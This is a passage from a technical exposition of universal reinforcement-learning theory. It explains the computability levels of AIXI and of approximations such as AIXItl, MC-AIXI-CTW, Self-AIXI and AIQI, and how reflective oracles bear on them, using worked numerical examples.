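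The lower bounds would be enough if ξ's probabilities summed to 1. Suppose the next reward is either 0 or 1, and the lower bounds so far are 0.55 for a reward of 1 and 0.25 for a reward of 0. The probability of a reward of 1 would then lie between 0.55 and 0.75, and more computation would narrow this range toward a single value. But ξ's probabilities can sum to less than 1. If the true ones are 0.6 and 0.3, the range never becomes narrower than 0.6 to 0.7, because the lower bounds don't show that 0.1 is missing.

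Predicting the next percept also requires dividing one rising total by another. The ratio can rise or fall, so it is no longer a lower bound. Leike proves that a program can still produce estimates that converge to the correct ratio, but cannot in general make them approach it from below.

### Levels of incomputability

The arithmetical hierarchy classifies problems by how many alternations of "there is" and "for every" it takes to state them. Its lowest levels correspond to what a program can do:

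| Level | What a program can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ1, computable | Stop with the correct answer | Is this number prime? |
| Σ1 | Stop if the answer is yes, but possibly run forever if it is no | Does this program ever halt? |
| Δ2, limit computable | Keep revising its answer, finitely many times, until it is correct | Does exactly one of these two programs halt? |
| Π2 | In general, not even settle on the correct answer | Does this program halt on every input? |
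| Δ3 | Settle on the correct answer if it can consult an oracle for the halting problem | Any question from the levels above |

For the third example, a program can run both candidates, start with the answer "no", change it to "yes" when one halts, and change it back if the other halts too. The answer is eventually correct, but there is generally no way to tell when it has become final. Leike argues that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise an ordinary computer cannot approach it.

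Comparing limits is difficult even when the agent knows its environment. A program can calculate the value of each action to any accuracy, but if two values agree to a thousand decimal places, they may be equal or may differ in a later place, so the program may never determine which action is better. An agent that accepts a loss of up to ε avoids this problem by calculating each value to within ε/2 and taking the action with the higher estimate.

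Leike's upper limits for infinite lifetimes are:

| Policy | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for a known computable environment | Δ2 | Δ1 |
| AIXI | Δ3 | Δ2 |
| AIXI, counting only histories that never end | Δ4 | Δ3 |

In each row, accepting a small loss lowers the level by one, because the agent no longer has to detect ties.

*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) describes AIXI's output as "asymptotically computable", meaning that an algorithm can produce trial actions that eventually settle on the correct one. This holds if one action is strictly better than the others. If two actions tie for best, the trial actions may alternate between them forever. Either action is optimal, but the algorithm never settles on a policy.

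Detecting a tie between two actions can be as hard as answering any Π2 question. In Leike's construction, action β gives a reward of 1 forever in every candidate environment. Action α does the same in the i-th candidate only if the i-th of infinitely many searches succeeds. The two actions therefore tie exactly when every search succeeds, and an agent that prefers α in a tie chooses α only in that case. Leike's proof uses a mixture built for the purpose. For AIXI's own mixture, Leike's table gives a weaker lower bound, at the level of the halting problem, and only for a particular universal machine.

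### Why no program is AIXI

AIXI is incomputable for every universal machine. Leike proves this by contradiction. If AIXI's policy were computable, there would be a computable environment that gave a reward of 0 as long as the agent followed this policy and a reward of 1 forever once it deviated. Bayesian agents learn the value of their own policy, so AIXI's expected value in this environment would approach 0. The environment's posterior weight would never fall below its positive prior weight, because the environment is deterministic and predicts every percept correctly. If the prior weight were one in a million, deviating would always be worth at least 0.000001. AIXI's expected value would eventually fall below this, so AIXI would have to deviate from its own policy, which is impossible.

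Accepting a loss of ε does not always make the policy computable. Leike constructs a universal machine for which any policy within 1/9 of AIXI's value solves the halting problem. Half of the mixture's weight goes to an environment that behaves like an ordinary mixture ξ until it has shown a code for some program. From then on, the action α gives a reward of 1/2 forever. If the agent chooses β instead, the environment runs the program and gives a reward of 1 forever if it halts, but produces no further percept if it does not. ξ itself has weight 1/8. If the program halts, β has a value of at least 1/2, and α at most 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. If it does not halt, α has a value of at least 1/4, and β at most 1/8. The difference is at least 1/8 in both cases, so a policy that may lose only 1/9 has to choose correctly for every program.

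Adding exploration does not necessarily make an agent less computable. BayesExp alternates between gathering information and following the Bayes-optimal policy, so it has the same problem with ties, but Leike gives a version that is limit computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal.

### Missing probability and lifetime

The last row of the table comes from a different treatment of the probability that ξ leaves unassigned. The usual value includes every reward the agent receives, even if the environment later stops producing percepts. Hutter's 2005 book instead defined value through histories that reach step m, then let m go to infinity. Leike points out that this amounts to assuming the agent survives forever.

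Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action β gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. An agent that counts all rewards chooses α. An agent that counts rewards only in histories that never end gives α a value of 0 and chooses β.

Counting only endless histories also makes the policy harder to compute, because it requires determining which environments never stop. Removing all programs with finite output from the mixture has the same effect. Leike proves that, for some universal machines, the resulting probabilities are not even limit computable. Solomonoff's rescaling, however, keeps the predictions limit computable.

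An infinite lifetime adds no level under the usual definition of value. Since rewards are non-negative, the value of the first m steps can only rise with m, so these values form another series of rising lower bounds. Under the other definition, an infinite lifetime does add a level, because the share of histories that reach step m can only fall as m grows, while a computer's estimate of that share rises with running time. With a fixed lifetime, there is no limit over m, so the extra level disappears. Even then, ξ is incomputable, but if the agent knows its environment and all probabilities and rewards are rational, a program can calculate the values exactly and detect every tie.

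### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl is a computable agent with limits on time and program length. Hutter rejects an obvious design for such an agent, which restricts the mixture to environments that programs of at most l bits can compute within t steps and then runs expectimax. He rejects it because the agent would still have to search the whole expectimax tree, and would only outperform other agents that also do so. A chess player that searches the whole tree within a reasonable time plays very poorly.

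AIXItl searches over policies instead. Each candidate is a program that outputs an action and a number, called its claim, for the future reward it would earn in the mixture ξ. Without some restriction, a program could be selected every time by outputting a huge claim. Hutter therefore requires that the claim never exceed the program's true value in ξ after any history. Since programs can approximate values in ξ from below, some programs meet this requirement with claims arbitrarily close to the best possible value.

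The algorithm has a setup phase and a cycle that repeats at every step:

1. Generate every string of l_P bits and check whether it is a proof, in a fixed formal system, that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs for which such a proof exists.
2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. At each step, run every remaining program on the full history for at most t computing steps. If a program does not finish, set its claim to 0 and its action to an arbitrary one.
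4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, observe the percept, and return to step 3.

For a small example, take the earlier two-armed problem with a lifetime of 2 and a known arm that pays 0.6. Let its mixture stand in for ξ, and suppose there are three candidates:

| Program | First action | True value | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Known arm | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B | Unknown arm, then the better arm | 1.3 | 1.3 |
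| C | Unknown arm, twice | 1.0 | 1.9 |

C overrates itself, so there is no proof that it doesn't, and the setup phase removes it. AIXItl then follows B and tries the unknown arm. If the shortest proof that B doesn't overrate itself were longer than l_P, only A would remain, and AIXItl would pull the known arm.

The computation time per step is of order t · 2^l. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, this is about a billion computing steps, or one second on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. With l = 100, it is about 4 · 10^16 years. The setup phase takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) computing steps, and l_P is typically much larger than l. With proofs limited to l_P = 200 bits, setup would take about 2 · 10^48 years.

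Hutter proves that AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any program that meets the limits on length, time and proof length. He calls this "effectively more or equally intelligent". The theorem does not cover programs that choose well but cannot make high claims for their choices, or programs whose claims are valid but have no proof within the length limit.

The theorem also compares the rewards that programs claim, not the rewards that AIXItl earns by switching between them. Suppose B claims 1.3 at the first step but 0 at the second, although it would still choose the better arm. A claims 0.6 at the second step. AIXItl follows B and tries the unknown arm, then switches to A and pulls the known arm even if the unknown arm gave a reward. Its expected total is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, less than either program would earn alone. A larger l would solve this problem by including a version of B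 that also makes an accurate claim at the second step. Hutter raises a related concern about chess, where it is hard to take over another player's strategy in the middle of a game.

Hutter stated in a short report in 2000 that AIXItl's behaviour converges to AIXI's as the limits on time, length and proofs grow. In his 2003 paper, he only expects this "in some sense". With any fixed limits, AIXItl is computable, so it cannot be weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

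AIXI and AIXItl also differ in which problems are hard for them. Given an RSA-encrypted message and its public key, AIXI needs very little experience to learn to decrypt it, because a short program can find the key's prime factors and recover the message. That program is extremely slow, but AIXI's definition ignores computing time. AIXItl has to find the factors during its setup phase, which would take longer than any practical time limit.

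### Context trees and Monte Carlo search

MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues described in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), uses a much smaller environment class. It encodes percepts as bits and assumes that the probability of the next bit depends on a limited number of recent bits. A context tree specifies which ones matter. One tree might always use the same probability, while another uses one probability after a 0 and a different one after a 1.

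The number of possible trees grows very quickly with their maximum depth. There are 2 trees at depth 1, 26 at depth 3 and 458,330 at depth 5. Context tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, calculates the exact Bayesian mixture over all of them without listing them. At each node s of the deepest tree, it computes

P(s) = 1/2 · P_stop(s) + 1/2 · P(0s) · P(1s)

Here P_stop(s) is the probability of the bits seen in context s if no earlier bits matter. The contexts 0s and 1s extend s by the next earlier bit. At the maximum depth, P(s) is P_stop(s). A new bit changes only the nodes on one path, so a tree of depth 50 needs 51 updates per bit.

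Suppose the maximum depth is 1, the preceding bit is 0, and the agent then observes 1, 0, 1, 0. The standard estimator predicts a 1 with probability (n_1 + 1/2)/(n + 1) after n_1 ones in n bits. Without context, it gives the sequence a probability of 1/2 · 1/4 · 1/2 · 3/8 = 3/128. With separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1, it gives 3/8 · 3/8 = 9/64. The two trees start with equal weights, so the tree that uses the preceding bit has a posterior weight of 6/7.

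MC-AIXI-CTW plans with Monte Carlo tree search. Unlike BAMCP, which draws one environment at the start of each simulation, it samples each percept from the mixture and updates the mixture along the simulated path. Veness and colleagues tested it on small problems such as tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a partially observable version of Pac-Man, and showed that a program based on AIXI could learn different tasks from experience. However, its environment class is restricted, so guarantees that assume the class contains the true environment may not apply. In the earlier example of a button that opens a door about 1,000 steps later, the class excludes the true environment unless the recent bits record the button press.

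### Self-AIXI

AIXI and its approximations search through possible futures before every action and discard most of this work. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent, Self-AIXI, that replaces the search with predictions of its own behaviour. Self-AIXI has the usual mixture ξ over environments and a second mixture, ζ, over policies. It treats each action it takes as evidence about which policy it is following, and updates ζ by Bayes' rule. It calculates the expected return from taking each available action and following ζ afterwards, then takes the action with the highest expected return.

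In the two-step problem with the known and unknown arms, suppose ζ predicts that the agent will choose its second arm at random. Trying the unknown arm first is then worth 0.5 + 1/2 · 0.8 + 1/2 · 0.3 = 1.05, while starting with the known arm is worth 0.6 + 0.55 = 1.15, so Self-AIXI starts with the known arm. If ζ instead predicts that the agent will choose the better arm at the second step, starting with the unknown arm is worth 1.3 and starting with the known arm is worth 1.2, so Self-AIXI tries the unknown arm first, as AIXI would.

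The agent improves because each choice is at least as good as ζ's average choice, and ζ then learns to predict these better choices. But the agent gets evidence about its own choices only after histories that occur. An agent that always pulls the known arm might keep predicting poorly what it would do after trying the other one.

Catt and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". This means roughly that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall from the Bayes-optimal value after an alternative action is less than 1/γ times the shortfall after its own action, or about 1.11 times at γ = 0.9. They conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic classes. They also assume that ζ gives positive weight to Self-AIXI's own policy.

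Under these assumptions, the expected difference between Self-AIXI's value in ξ and the Bayes-optimal value tends to zero in every environment of the class. Self-AIXI's rewards in the true environment also converge to AIXI's only if ξ's predictions of what would happen if AIXI took over become accurate. Another theorem shows that Self-AIXI is self-optimising, but it requires ζ to do almost as well in the mixture as the policies that learn each environment. Catt and colleagues had not found interesting classes that satisfy all the theorem's conditions.

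Because Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, it also shares AIXI's faults. With a dogmatic prior over environments, it would learn to imitate an agent that does not explore. Catt and colleagues tested approximations of both agents that used context tree weighting and Monte Carlo search. Self-AIXI's approximation did better in three of five environments and equally well in the other two.

### AIQI

Self-AIXI still needs a model of the environment to calculate returns. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that removes this requirement. AIQI predicts each action's return directly from the history, without predicting observations or simulating the future. With probability 1 − τ it takes the action with the highest predicted return, and otherwise it chooses uniformly at random among all actions.

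AIQI learns from returns over H steps, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. With H = 3, γ = 0.5 and M = 10, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 give a normalised return of 0.5 · (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625, which AIQI records as 0.6. A return is known only after its last reward. At step 10, the latest complete return is the one from step 7, which covers steps 7, 8 and 9. AIQI therefore inserts returns into the history only every N steps, with N at least H, and uses N predictors so that one of them can predict a return at each step. Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture. At γ = 0.9, covering 99 per cent of the discount weight requires H = 44, and therefore at least 44 predictors.

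The main assumption, called a "grain of truth", is that each mixture gives positive weight to the true distribution of returns, which depends on the environment and on AIQI's own policy. Under this assumption, Kim and Lee prove that for every ε > 0, there are settings with which AIQI's loss eventually stays within ε, with probability 1. They also prove that AIQI becomes ε-optimal in the mixture ξ. They apply the same method to Self-AIXI and obtain asymptotic ε-optimality without assuming that it is sensible off-policy.

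Lattimore and Hutter's theorem rules out such a guarantee for deterministic policies when ε is below 1/4, but AIQI keeps taking some actions at random. These random actions also make it dangerous where mistakes are permanent. With τ = 0.01 and two actions, AIQI takes each action with a probability of at least 0.005 at every step. In the standing offer, it would go through the door within 200 steps on average, whatever its predictions. AIQI is also not necessarily self-optimising, so it may not use what could be learned from the history of another policy that has explored for it.

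### Reflective oracles

The class of all computable policies does not contain Self-AIXI, because Self-AIXI is incomputable when its environment class is universal. Adding Self-AIXI to the class changes the mixture over policies, which in turn changes Self-AIXI. AIQI has the same problem with its return predictors, as does an AIXI agent that must predict another AIXI agent.

Reflective oracles solve this problem. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with probability above p?", where the program may also consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if it is exactly p. For example, a program could ask whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any deterministic answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead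 answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

The same rule means that the agent doesn't need to detect ties. It can ask the oracle which of two actions has the higher value. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer randomly, but both actions are then optimal. A Bayes-optimal policy for a class of environments that use the oracle can therefore use the same oracle. Kim and Lee note that AIQI must also be able to break ties at random to belong to such a class.

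Leike proves that some reflective oracle is limit computable, so a Bayes-optimal agent that uses it is also limit computable and loses no value. AIXI with a fixed rule for breaking ties, however, may not be limit computable. Leike also shows that Thompson sampling agents over this class converge to ε-Nash equilibria in unknown computable environments with several agents. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025) extends this approach to a wider range of games, again with limit-computable classes.

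An ordinary computer can therefore approximate a reflective agent's action probabilities, and the estimates converge for every history. No computable limit exists on how long this takes, so an agent that has to act by a deadline cannot know how far its current estimates are from the final ones.
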